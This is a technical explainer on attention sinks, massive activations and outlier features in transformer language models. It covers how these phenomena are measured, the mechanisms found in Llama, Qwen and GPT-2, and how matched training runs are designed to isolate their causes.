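# Training matched transformers that differ in one component, to find what causes attention sinks, massive activations and other internal phenomena

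## Transformer components, attention sinks and massive activations

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Almost all of these models use the transformer architecture, which represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises those lists layer by layer. Researchers keep finding the same oddities inside trained transformers. Many attention heads, the parts that carry information from one token to another, give most of their weight to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. A few of the numbers also grow thousands of times larger than the numbers around them. Either some component of the architecture causes these oddities, or any network that learns to predict text would develop them. The answer matters in practice because engineers can replace a component if it is the cause.

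Comparing existing models gives limited evidence about what causes attention sinks. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists several differences between GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Meta's Llama models. The two use different formulas to rescale activations, different methods to mark word order and different nonlinear functions. Only Llama puts a special start token before the text, and only GPT-2 has bias terms in its feed-forward layers. Yet both attend heavily to the first token. It is the most attended token in 76% of all pairs of a head and a query position in a medium-sized GPT-2, and in up to 98% of heads in Llama models.

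Kaul and colleagues take this to rule out the components that differ as causes. The inference holds only for a particular version of a component. If a model with Llama's normalization also shows the phenomenon, GPT-2's normalization is not necessary for it, but normalization of some kind might be. Similarly, both models encode position, and having any position encoding at all might be the cause. Kaul and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it by training a GPT-2 without position encoding, in which the first token still dominated. Anything else the two models share could still be the cause.

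The cause is even harder to find when only one of the models shows a phenomenon. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, fed several models a single repeated token. In the largest GPT-2 model, 62% of heads still concentrated their attention on the first copy, while in Llama 2 7B (7B stands for seven billion parameters) no head did. Any of the differences above could be the cause, as could the training data or the size of the models. To isolate the cause, researchers can train models that are identical except for one component and measure the phenomenon in each, which requires knowing what the components are.

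### Inside one transformer layer

Every token enters the first layer as a vector of $d$ numbers. In Llama 2 7B, $d$ is 4,096 and there are 32 layers. Each of the $d$ places in the vector is a channel, and the single number at one token and one channel is an activation. A layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers call it a feed-forward network). Neither block overwrites the vector that it receives. It computes a correction and adds it:

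$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is a token's vector on arrival at block $i$, $F_i$ is the block, and Norm is a rescaling step. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the same rule as a running sum:

$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{Norm}(h_j))$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. Blocks can only add to it, so a huge value that an early block adds stays until a later block adds its negative.

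**Attention.** The attention block is the only place where information passes between tokens. It contains several heads side by side, 32 per layer in Llama 2 7B. Each head multiplies every token's normalized vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is the dot product of query $i$ and key $j$, divided by the square root of the head's width. A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, so that no token can draw on later ones. Softmax then turns the scores into weights:

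$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i k_j^\top/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i k_{j'}^\top/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}$$

The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. The block concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by one more matrix.

Softmax makes each token's attention weights add up to one, and its exponential exaggerates differences between scores. If one key scores 4 and nine others score 0, the first key gets 86% of the weight. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports a widely discussed explanation of why attention concentrates on the first token, which starts from this sum-to-one rule. When no earlier token is relevant to a query, softmax still distributes the full weight, and the surplus collects somewhere. The causal mask makes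 token 1 the only token that every other token can attend to, while token 1 can attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1.

**The MLP.** An MLP block treats each token separately. In its plain form it is two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them, and GPT-2 uses this form with a function called GeLU and with the bias vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

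Llama models use a gated MLP, in which each hidden unit is the product of two projections of the input. The usual version is SwiGLU, without biases:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{gated}}(x) = (\mathrm{Swish}(xW_1) \odot xW_2)\,W_3$$

Here $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, also called SiLU, is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. When both projections grow together, their product grows quadratically, so multiplying the input by ten along some direction multiplies the output by about a hundred. A gated MLP is therefore an obvious candidate for the cause of very large activations.

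**Normalization.** The rescaling step comes in two common forms. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the token's vector and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$ (here a number, not the function in the MLP), while RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}\odot\gamma$$

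The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, with one entry per channel. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm and Llama uses RMSNorm. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) treats the two norms as one formula in which centring can be turned on or off.

Without their learned vectors, LayerNorm turns a token's four activations (1, 1, 1, 9) into (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73), and RMSNorm turns them into (0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 1.96). Sun, Canziani and colleagues prove that no entry can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ after RMSNorm, where $d$ is the number of activations per token. This limit is 2 here and 64 in Llama 2 7B. Raising the 9 to 9,000 would therefore barely change the large entry after RMSNorm, but it would shrink the other three almost to zero.

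The place of the normalization matters as well as its formula:

$$\text{pre-norm: } h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)) \qquad \text{post-norm: } \mathrm{Norm}(h + F(h))$$

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, which rescales the residual stream after every block. Most language models since then, including GPT-2 and Llama, use pre-norm, in which each block receives a rescaled copy of the stream. The stream itself keeps growing until it is normalized just before the prediction. Sandwich normalization is pre-norm with a second normalization on the block's output, which gives $h + \mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)))$, where $h$ is the residual stream and $F$ is the block. QK normalization rescales the queries and keys inside the attention block.

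**Positional encoding.** The dot product of a query and a key takes no account of where the two tokens stand. Apart from the causal mask, word order has to come in by some other route, and the matched experiments try several:

- Learned: the model adds a trainable vector $p_t$ to the token at position $t$, as GPT-2 does.
- Sinusoidal: the added vector is fixed and consists of the sines and cosines of $\omega_i t$, with frequencies $\omega_i = 10000^{-2(i-1)/d}$.
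- ALiBi: each head subtracts $m(i-j)$ from the score, so that distant tokens score lower; the slope $m$ is fixed and runs from 1/2 to 1/256 in a layer with eight heads.
- Rotary: the head rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, which makes their product depend on the distance between them. Llama uses this.
- None: the model has only the causal mask to go by.

Position encoding explains the puzzle of the repeated token. With rotary encoding, copies of one token start out as identical vectors. A weighted average of identical values is that same value, so the attention block returns the same output for every copy. Gu and colleagues prove by induction that the copies stay identical through all the layers, so nothing distinguishes the first one. Learned position vectors make the copies differ from the start. Most of the other phenomena are harder to explain with algebra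 alone.

### Sinks, massive activations and outlier features

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao and colleagues introduced the name in 2023. Su and colleagues exclude tokens that draw much attention because they matter to the text. Their examples of sinks are start tokens, punctuation and, in the older model BERT, the separator tokens between sentences. Gu and colleagues add that the first token tends to have an unusually small value vector, so a head that gives it most of the weight adds little to the residual stream.

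A massive activation is an extreme value in a few channels of the residual stream at a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon and offers a loose criterion, a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. In its test of Llama 2 7B on a short sentence, the four largest of about 40,000 activations in one middle layer were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. All four were in two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The fifth largest, 157, was nearly 800 times the median, which shows how loose the criterion is, since the paper counts at most four activations as massive.

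An outlier feature is a channel whose activations are large across many tokens or on average. In the invented numbers below, token 1 has a massive activation in channel 2, and channel 3 is an outlier feature.

| Token | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.4 |

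Outlier features and massive activations are not always so clearly separate in real models. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied an earlier and fairly strict definition of outlier features, which requires magnitudes above 6 at more than 6% of tokens and in more than a quarter of layers, on over 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 such channels in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none of these carried massive activations. Kaul and colleagues, looking mainly at GPT-2, describe channels that are large at every token and largest at the first. The definition from He and colleagues covers any channel whose magnitudes are well above the layer's average, so a channel with one massive activation can qualify. A claim that some component "removes outliers" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

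Attention sinks, massive activations and outlier features all complicate interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes. Researchers often use attention weights to see which words a model draws on, but in a head with a strong sink, most of the weight goes to the first token. Massive activations also distort comparisons between token vectors. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the tokens with massive activations become almost indistinguishable after normalization, with cosine similarities close to 1, however different they were a layer earlier. Outlier features affect work that assigns a role to each channel, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier channels correspond to nothing meaningful in the text.

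Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and computing time. The simplest 8-bit scheme divides the range from zero to the largest magnitude into 127 equal steps. With a largest activation of 2,622, one step is about 20.6, and every value below 10.3 rounds to zero. The hundredth largest activation in the Llama 2 7B example is 10.6, so only about a hundred of some 40,000 numbers would stay nonzero. Deleting the massive activations doesn't solve the problem, because Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the model collapses without them.

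Quantizing weights can also badly degrade a model. Kaul and colleagues stored the weights of existing models in 4 bits with a basic method and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction error, so lower is better). Perplexity rose from 37.8 to 4,456 in the smallest GPT-2 and from 7.7 to more than 191,000 in Llama 2 7B. They link this to outlier channels because, in the models they trained themselves, the largest weights are those that act on such channels. Practical quantization schemes avoid such failures but need extra machinery to handle the outliers.

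### How to put numbers on them

Gu and colleagues measure sinks in two steps. Each head gets a score, the mean attention to token 1 over all query positions in a sequence of $T$ tokens:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i,1}$$

A head is a sink head if its score exceeds 0.3, and the sink ratio is the percentage of heads that are sink heads. For example, if the attention to token 1 in a four-token sequence is 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is the average, 2.4 / 4 = 0.6, so the head is a sink head.

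Four tokens are too few for this, though. A head that spread its attention evenly would give token 1 the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52, so it would pass the 0.3 threshold without having a sink. Gu and colleagues use 64 tokens, where an even spread scores only 0.07. They chose the threshold by trying several on existing models, and they say there is no principled reason to prefer 0.3. Since the ratio tends to fall as sequences get longer, figures are comparable only at the same sequence length.

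The small, unmodified baseline model has 80 heads (10 layers of 8) and a sink ratio of 18.18%, or about 14.5 heads on average over 100 sequences. Each head accounts for 1.25 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between two such models is a difference of about two heads. Because the ratio only counts heads above a threshold, it drops a head that falls from 0.31 to 0.29 but still includes one that falls from 0.95 to 0.35.

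Sun, Canziani and colleagues keep the 0.3 threshold and the 64-token sequences but count a head if any token in the first half of the sequence passes the threshold. On the same model and text, their ratio can only be equal or higher, because it also includes sinks on later tokens. Their 7B baseline has 1,024 heads and a ratio of 46.0%, or about 471 heads. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 18.18% of Gu and colleagues, because both the models and the measures differ.

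The simplest measure of massive activations is the largest activation, meaning the greatest magnitude anywhere in the residual stream. In the invented table it is 2,000, and without the massive activation it would be 9. This measure depends on scale, so doubling every activation doubles it even though nothing stands out more than before. He and colleagues therefore also divide the largest magnitude at each token by the median magnitude at that token, and average this ratio over tokens.

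Kurtosis measures how far a few channels dominate the size of a vector. In its simplest form it is the mean fourth power of the entries divided by the square of their mean square:

$$\mathrm{kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}$$

Uncentred kurtosis, the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square, equals 1 when all entries have the same magnitude and approaches $d$, the number of entries, when a single one dominates. For (1, 1, 1, 9), the mean fourth power is 1,641 and the mean square is 21, which gives 1,641/441, or 3.72, close to the maximum of 4. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), a paper on training with 8-bit numbers, uses a measure of this sort as an early warning of divergence. In one failed run, it behaved abnormally long before the loss diverged.

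Papers use different formulas for kurtosis. Kaul and colleagues subtract the mean first, as is standard in statistics, and their formula gives 2.33 for (1, 1, 1, 9). He and colleagues take each channel's root mean square over all tokens, then compute the kurtosis of those $d$ numbers without subtracting the mean. If activations followed a normal distribution with the same spread in every channel, Kaul and colleagues' formula would give about 3 and He and colleagues' about 1.

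Massive activations and outlier features can both produce a high kurtosis, so kurtosis also can't be used to tell them apart. In the invented table, token 1, which has the massive activation, scores 4.00 by the simple formula, and token 2, which has only the outlier feature, scores 3.97. Averaging over tokens first does not help much, because a single value of 2,622 at one token among 4,096 gives its channel a root mean square of 41, even if the channel is near zero everywhere else.

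## What trained models show, and why they cannot settle the cause

Gu and colleagues found attention sinks in every released model family they measured, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. The table gives the sink ratios. The random sequences consist of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | – |
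| Llama 2 7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 92.88% |
| Llama 2 13B | 91.69% | – | 90.94% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 88.34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 98.85% |

Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so a ratio of 99.02% leaves only about ten without a sink. The ratio stayed much the same across 17 kinds of text, including computer code, emails and legal documents. Random tokens lowered it by 2 to 8 percentage points in three of the models and by 22 in Mistral 7B. Most sink heads therefore keep their sinks even when the text is meaningless, though some of Mistral's apparently don't.

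Gu and colleagues found sinks even in Pythia-14M, a research model with 14 million parameters. It is less clear whether the ratio grows with size. The main text of their paper reports such growth only within the Pythia family, while an appendix reports it within model families generally. Stronger sinks also don't go with better performance across families. Meta's OPT models have stronger sinks than Pythia models of similar size but perform about equally well on a sentence-completion test.

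Jamba is a hybrid model in which only 4 of 32 layers use attention. The others are Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a running state. Two versions of Jamba had sink ratios of 88.48% and 87.88%, so sinks can form even when most layers don't use attention. The four attention layers might still be enough to cause them.

The cleanest comparison in the table is between each chat model and its base model. The chat model starts from the base model's weights, keeps the same architecture and is trained further on instructions. The base models already have nearly all the sinks, so pre-training must produce them. No two models in the table differ only in normalization or only in the MLP. Researchers have instead looked inside individual models to see how the sink forms.

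### Where extreme values enter and leave

Massive activations and attention sinks usually fall on the same tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the computation that links them in Llama and Qwen models. They count attention and MLP blocks separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks, with attention at the odd numbers and MLPs at the even ones.

The first token's activations are ordinary until an early block, called a step-up block, writes extreme values into a few channels. Later blocks typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those channels, so the extreme values persist through most of the network. Near the end, one or more step-down blocks bring the channels back to normal by adding values of about the same size as the extreme ones and the opposite sign.

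| Model | Blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block in the table is an MLP, but attention blocks contribute to the cancellation. In Qwen3 14B, an attention block does all of it.

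*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plots the length of one token's vector and the attention that token receives at each layer of Llama 2 7B. Both jump at the same point. This timing fits the explanation that the extreme values cause the sink, but the two could also share a cause.

### The gated MLP as a quadratic amplifier

The MLPs in these models are gated, so each hidden unit multiplies two projections of the input. Let $x$ be a token's normalized vector, $g_i$ and $u_i$ the weights of the two projections in hidden unit $i$, and $w_{k,i}$ the weight from that unit to output channel $k$. One of the projections first passes through SiLU, which barely changes large positive inputs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations fall in this range in the step-up and step-down MLPs of Llama 2 7B. For these tokens SiLU drops out,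 and the output in channel $k$ becomes

$$F_k(x) \approx \sum_i w_{k,i}\,(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = x^\top S_k\, x$$

Here $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that gathers all the weights leading to channel $k$. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and each has a strength, its eigenvalue. In an ordinary channel no eigenvalue stands out. In the channels with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others, so only its direction $s$, a vector of length 1, matters much:

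$$F_k(x) \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of channels, if its learned scale is counted as part of the weights that follow. The dot product $s \cdot x$ is then $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Squaring it gives

$$F_k(x) \approx \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta$$

The paper prints this last step as $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which leaves out the square.

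With 4,096 channels, a token that points along $s$ gets an output of $4{,}096\lambda$, and a token at an angle of 60 degrees gets $1{,}024\lambda$. For a vector in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output averages only $\lambda$. The MLP can produce a value thousands of times larger for one token than for another, even though normalization gives both the same length. The formula gives the same output for $s$ and $-s$, but the real block does not, because SiLU returns almost zero for large negative inputs.

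The affected channels in a model share nearly the same direction $s$ and differ in $\lambda$. This explains why they all become extreme at the same tokens, and why the ratio between them hardly changes from one token to the next. The four massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B, in two channels at two tokens, fit this pattern. The ratio of 2,622 to 1,547 is within 1% of the ratio of 802 to 477.

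Li and colleagues found much the same mechanism by examining individual hidden units. In an early MLP of Llama 2 7B, unit 7890 has unusually large weights in both projections. The first token aligns with the unit's gate weights and activates it strongly, while later tokens barely activate it. The unit's output weights are near zero except in a few channels, such as channel 2533, so almost all of its output goes to those channels. The paper places this MLP in layer 1, which is the second layer if the count starts at zero, and that layer's MLP is block 4 in the table above.

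### Why almost any first token triggers it

A token gets a massive activation only if its vector points along $s$, and in the first position almost any token's vector does. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of each vocabulary developed massive activations in the first position, but rarely in later ones. The 113 exceptions among Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their embeddings were still close to their values before training.

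The explanation starts from the causal mask. Because the first token gives itself all its attention in every head, the whole attention block reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(x_1) = x_1 \sum_h W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

Here $W_V^{(h)}$ is the value matrix of head $h$, and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the part of the output matrix that acts on that head. A first token always goes through this one matrix, whereas a later token gets a mixture of values that changes with the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the matrix maps first tokens toward $s$. The formula alone doesn't imply this, because a fixed matrix can send different tokens in different directions, so the common direction has to come from the learned weights.

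Full stops and line breaks after the first position can get massive activations. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, such a token attends mostly to itself in several early-layer heads, so it receives mostly its own value vector, much as a first token does.

Li and colleagues tested the role of the mask by changing it in a trained Llama 2 7B. They prevented the token at position 10 from attending to any earlier token and left the other tokens' attention unchanged. That token became a new sink, and the same intervention had the same effect in Llama 3 8B. This is strong evidence that, in these models, being able to attend only to itself can make a token a sink even when it isn't first.

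Their explanation of this result differs from the one above. A later token's attention output averages many value vectors, which reduces variation. If a head spread its attention evenly over ten unrelated values, the variance would fall to a tenth. The first token's output is not an average, so it tends to lie further from the mean. To test this, they moved an arbitrary token's attention output further from the mean, and the token became a sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not make the token a sink, so increasing the output's size isn't enough.

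If the quadratic account is right, distance from the mean can't be the full explanation, because a token far from the mean in an unrelated direction would still have a small $\cos\theta$. The learned weights again have to link distance from the mean to a large $\cos\theta$. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise trace the first-position sink to a subnetwork of two blocks. They attribute the sink to the structure of causal attention and find that it doesn't require the token's meaning.

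### How normalization makes a distinctive key

Extreme values in the residual stream reach the next attention block only after normalization. Suppose a token has 4,096 channels, with one at 2,000 and the rest at 1. Its root mean square is about 31.3, so RMSNorm turns the 2,000 into about 64 and each 1 into about 0.03.

The normalized vector stays within RMSNorm's limit of 64. It is sparse, since one entry accounts for almost all of its length, and it is nearly the same for any token with a massive activation in that channel. If another token has 2,000 in the same channel and unrelated values of about the same size as before in the others, the two normalized vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.999. Real models have a few such channels instead of one, but the ratios between them are fixed, so the result is the same.

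Li and colleagues measured this in Llama 2 7B. After the normalization that follows the step-up MLP, the first token's entry in channel 2533 was 1.26, or 263 times the average magnitude of 0.0048. This is far below 64, presumably because the learned scale in RMSNorm multiplies this channel by a small number. But the channel still dominates the vector's direction, which is what matters here.

The late cancellation seems to matter because, if the extreme values remained in the stream at the final normalization, the model would predict the second token from almost the same vector whatever the first token was.

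When a single channel $c$ dominates the normalized vector, multiplying it by a head's key matrix $W_K$ amounts to picking out one row of the matrix:

$$k_1 \approx \pm\sqrt{d}\,(W_K)_{c,:}$$

If the rows are similar in size and their contributions have random signs, the other 4,095 channels in the example would change this key by only about 3% of its length. The token's original content therefore has almost no influence on the key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the keys of such tokens typically occupy only one or two dimensions, although each head in Llama 2 7B has 128.

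The first token's key hardly ever changes, so training can fit a head's queries to it. If ordinary queries point more toward this key than toward the keys of other tokens, the first token gets a high score regardless of the text. If its score is 5 higher than the scores of 63 other tokens, which are all equal, it gets 70% of the attention. No sink forms in a head whose queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, even though the first token's key is just as constant there.

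Gu and colleagues' measurements in Llama 3 8B support this explanation. The first token's keys are shorter than other tokens' keys, which alone would make its scores smaller, but its scores are high because the angle between its key and the queries is small. Li and colleagues compared the heads in one early layer of Llama 2 7B and found that nearly all tokens gave the first token a positive score in heads where its key lined up with the main direction of the query matrix. These measurements describe how a sink head works, but they don't explain why training turned some heads into sink heads and not others.

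### One mechanism among several

GPT-2 produces its sink in another way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studied the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned bias vector $b_Q$ to every query, so the score that token $i$ gives token $j$ contains the term $b_Q \cdot k_j$, which is the same for every $i$. When this term is large for the first token, all later tokens attend more to that token.

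The first layer's MLP makes that value large. It turns the first token's position vector into a vector with extreme values in three channels. The key matrices of most later layers map those three channels to roughly the direction of the query bias. So massive activations play a part in GPT-2 too, but they come from the position vector and act through a bias that Llama models don't have.

Ran-Milo and colleagues disabled parts of this circuit in the trained model. They measured the average attention to the first token from tokens in the second half of 40-token texts, in all but the first three layers and the last. Replacing the first position vector nearly abolished the sink. Disabling the query biases, the MLP blocks or the key weights for the three extreme channels weakened it, while a control on three random channels left it unchanged:

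| Change to the trained GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all MLP blocks | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme channels | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 |

The trained model clearly relies on these parts, but none of them is necessary for sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to some models without query biases, others without position encoding and others without MLP blocks, all of which still develop sinks. They also suggest that sinks do something the computation itself requires, and that training produces them with whatever components are available. Studying GPT-2 and Llama alone can't establish this, because both have softmax attention, a causal mask and pre-norm, and the sink might depend on any of these.

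The two families also differ in many ways at once:

| | GPT-2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | Learned vectors added to the tokens | Rotation of queries and keys |
| Normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| MLP | Two matrices with GeLU | Gated, with SwiGLU |
| Biases in the MLP | Yes | No |
| Biases on queries, keys and values | Yes | No |
| Start token before the text | No | Yes |
| Smallest model | 124 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
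| Training text | Collected by OpenAI | Collected by Meta |

Even with only two options per row, the first six rows alone allow 64 combinations, and the two families cover two of them. The difference in sink ratio between GPT-2 XL (77%) and Llama 2 7B (92%) could come from two large effects that partly cancel.

Studying more released models adds less evidence than their number suggests. Sun, Canziani and colleagues note that Llama's design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. If all these models have pre-norm and gated MLPs, finding sinks in each of them is little evidence of what would happen without either. The agreement between Llama and Qwen on step-up blocks has the same weakness.

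Training data can also change attention sinks while the architecture stays the same. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes secondary sinks that appear in the middle layers, often far into the text. In a 14B DeepSeek model, for example, they occurred at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. These sinks are weak or absent in small base models, but they become more prominent when Qwen2 is trained further on large amounts of mathematical text to produce Qwen2-Math. Someone who compared model families without accounting for training data could easily attribute such a difference to the architecture.

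Interventions on a trained model avoid the problem of comparing model families, because everything else stays fixed. But they remove a component from a network whose other weights have adapted to it. Skipping the MLP blocks in GPT-2 halves the attention to the first token. A model trained without MLP blocks can still learn to form a sink another way, as the attention-only model of Sun, Canziani and colleagues did.

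## How a set of matched runs is designed and read

Training a model again from scratch avoids this problem, because the other weights can adapt to the change from the start. Matched runs are training runs that share their data, optimizer, size and schedule and differ in one chosen component. The unmodified model is the baseline, and a model with one changed component is a variant. The procedure has five steps:

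1. Choose a phenomenon and a measure of it, such as attention sinks and the sink ratio.
2. Train a baseline and check that it shows the phenomenon.
3. Change one component and leave the rest of the recipe alone.
4. Train the variant from scratch.
5. Compare the measure in the two models, provided that they predict text about equally well.

The check in step 2 matters because a phenomenon's absence from a variant is informative only if the baseline shows it. Gu and colleagues saw sinks emerge in their small baseline only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, so an experiment that stopped earlier would have found no sinks in any variant.

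Step 5 relies on validation loss, the average of $-\log p$ over held-out text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The small baseline reaches 3.73, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.4% for the right token. A much higher loss makes the comparison useless, as happened with two of Gu and colleagues' models. One, trained with very strong weight decay (a constant pull of the weights toward zero), had a loss of 5.24 and a sink ratio of 0.01%. The other, which used a relative position encoding, had a loss of 5.45 and a sink ratio of 35.53%. We can learn little from either sink ratio about models that have learned to predict text.

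### The 60M and 7B setups

Most of the evidence from matched runs comes from two studies. Gu and colleagues trained small models with the Llama 2 design. These have ten layers, a hidden size of 768 and an MLP size of 1,536, which gives about 59 million weights in the attention and MLP matrices. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters. They followed the published Llama recipe and took missing details from the open codebases torchtitan and Olmo.

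| | 60M baseline | 7B baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 10 | 32 |
| Channels | 768 | 4,096 |
| Heads per layer | 8, of width 96 | 32, of width 128 |
| Hidden size of the MLP | 1,536 | 11,008 |
| Training text | 5B tokens of the Pile | 100B tokens of DCLM |
| Context length | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Tokens per step | 1M | 2M |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
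| Warm-up | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prediction quality | Loss of 3.73 on Pile-CC | Perplexity of 10.1 on C4 |
| Sink ratio | 18.18% | 46.0% |

The small models train for 20,000 steps of 1 million tokens, or 20 billion tokens in total, which is about four passes through their 5 billion tokens of text. Gu and colleagues join the documents end to end and cut the result into chunks of 2,048 tokens, so a chunk can begin mid-sentence and its first token is often an ordinary word. They also measure the sink ratio without a start token, so a special token can't explain the sinks they find.

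The appendix on the 7B models lists 5,000 training steps of 2 million tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total, but the main text gives 100 billion. The number of steps is probably a misprint for 50,000, since a warm-up of 2,000 steps would otherwise take up 40% of training.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues evaluate on up to 1,024 × 4,096 tokens sampled from C4, a collection of web text, and cut the text into chunks that fit each model's context window. To score a token for the sink ratio, they add up the attention it receives in a 64-token sequence and divide by 64, even though earlier tokens can't attend to it. A token at position 32 can therefore score at most 33/64, or 0.52, and to pass the threshold of 0.3 it must receive an average of 58% of the attention from itself and the tokens after it. Gu and colleagues divide only by the number of tokens that can attend to the token being scored.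 The two formulas agree for the first token, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues' formula is stricter for later ones.

Excluding embeddings, the 7B baseline has about 110 times as many parameters as the small one. If training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, one 7B run takes as much compute as roughly 550 small ones. The small models train on about 340 tokens per parameter, compared with 15 for the 7B models. A result that appears in both studies therefore holds across very different conditions. When the studies disagree, the reason could be model size, length of training or the data.

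### What "otherwise matched" can mean

A new component often changes the number of parameters, the amount of computation or both, so researchers have to choose what to hold constant. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), a comparison of many proposed changes to the transformer, includes models that match the standard design in one respect but not in another:

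| Model | Parameters | Operations | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 223M | 11.1T | 1.865 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100M | 11.8T | 1.775 |
| Funnel Transformer | 223M | 1.9T | 1.925 |
| Plain MLP with GeLU | 223M | 11.1T | 1.863 |
| Gated MLP with GeLU | 223M | 11.1T | 1.807 |

The Switch Transformer has many alternative MLPs and sends each token through only one of them. It has five times as many parameters as the standard model but needs about the same computation. The Funnel Transformer has the standard number of parameters but needs about a sixth of the computation, because it shortens the sequence between layers. The model with a gated MLP matches the standard one in both parameters and computation, and predicts text better.

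Matching a plain MLP to a gated one takes a small calculation, because the gated one has a third weight matrix. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), the paper that introduced SwiGLU, compensates by giving gated MLPs two thirds of the hidden units. With 768 channels, as in the small baseline, the weights per layer are:

$$\text{gated: } 3 \times 768 \times 1{,}536 = 3{,}538{,}944 \qquad \text{plain: } 2 \times 768 \times 2{,}304 = 3{,}538{,}944$$

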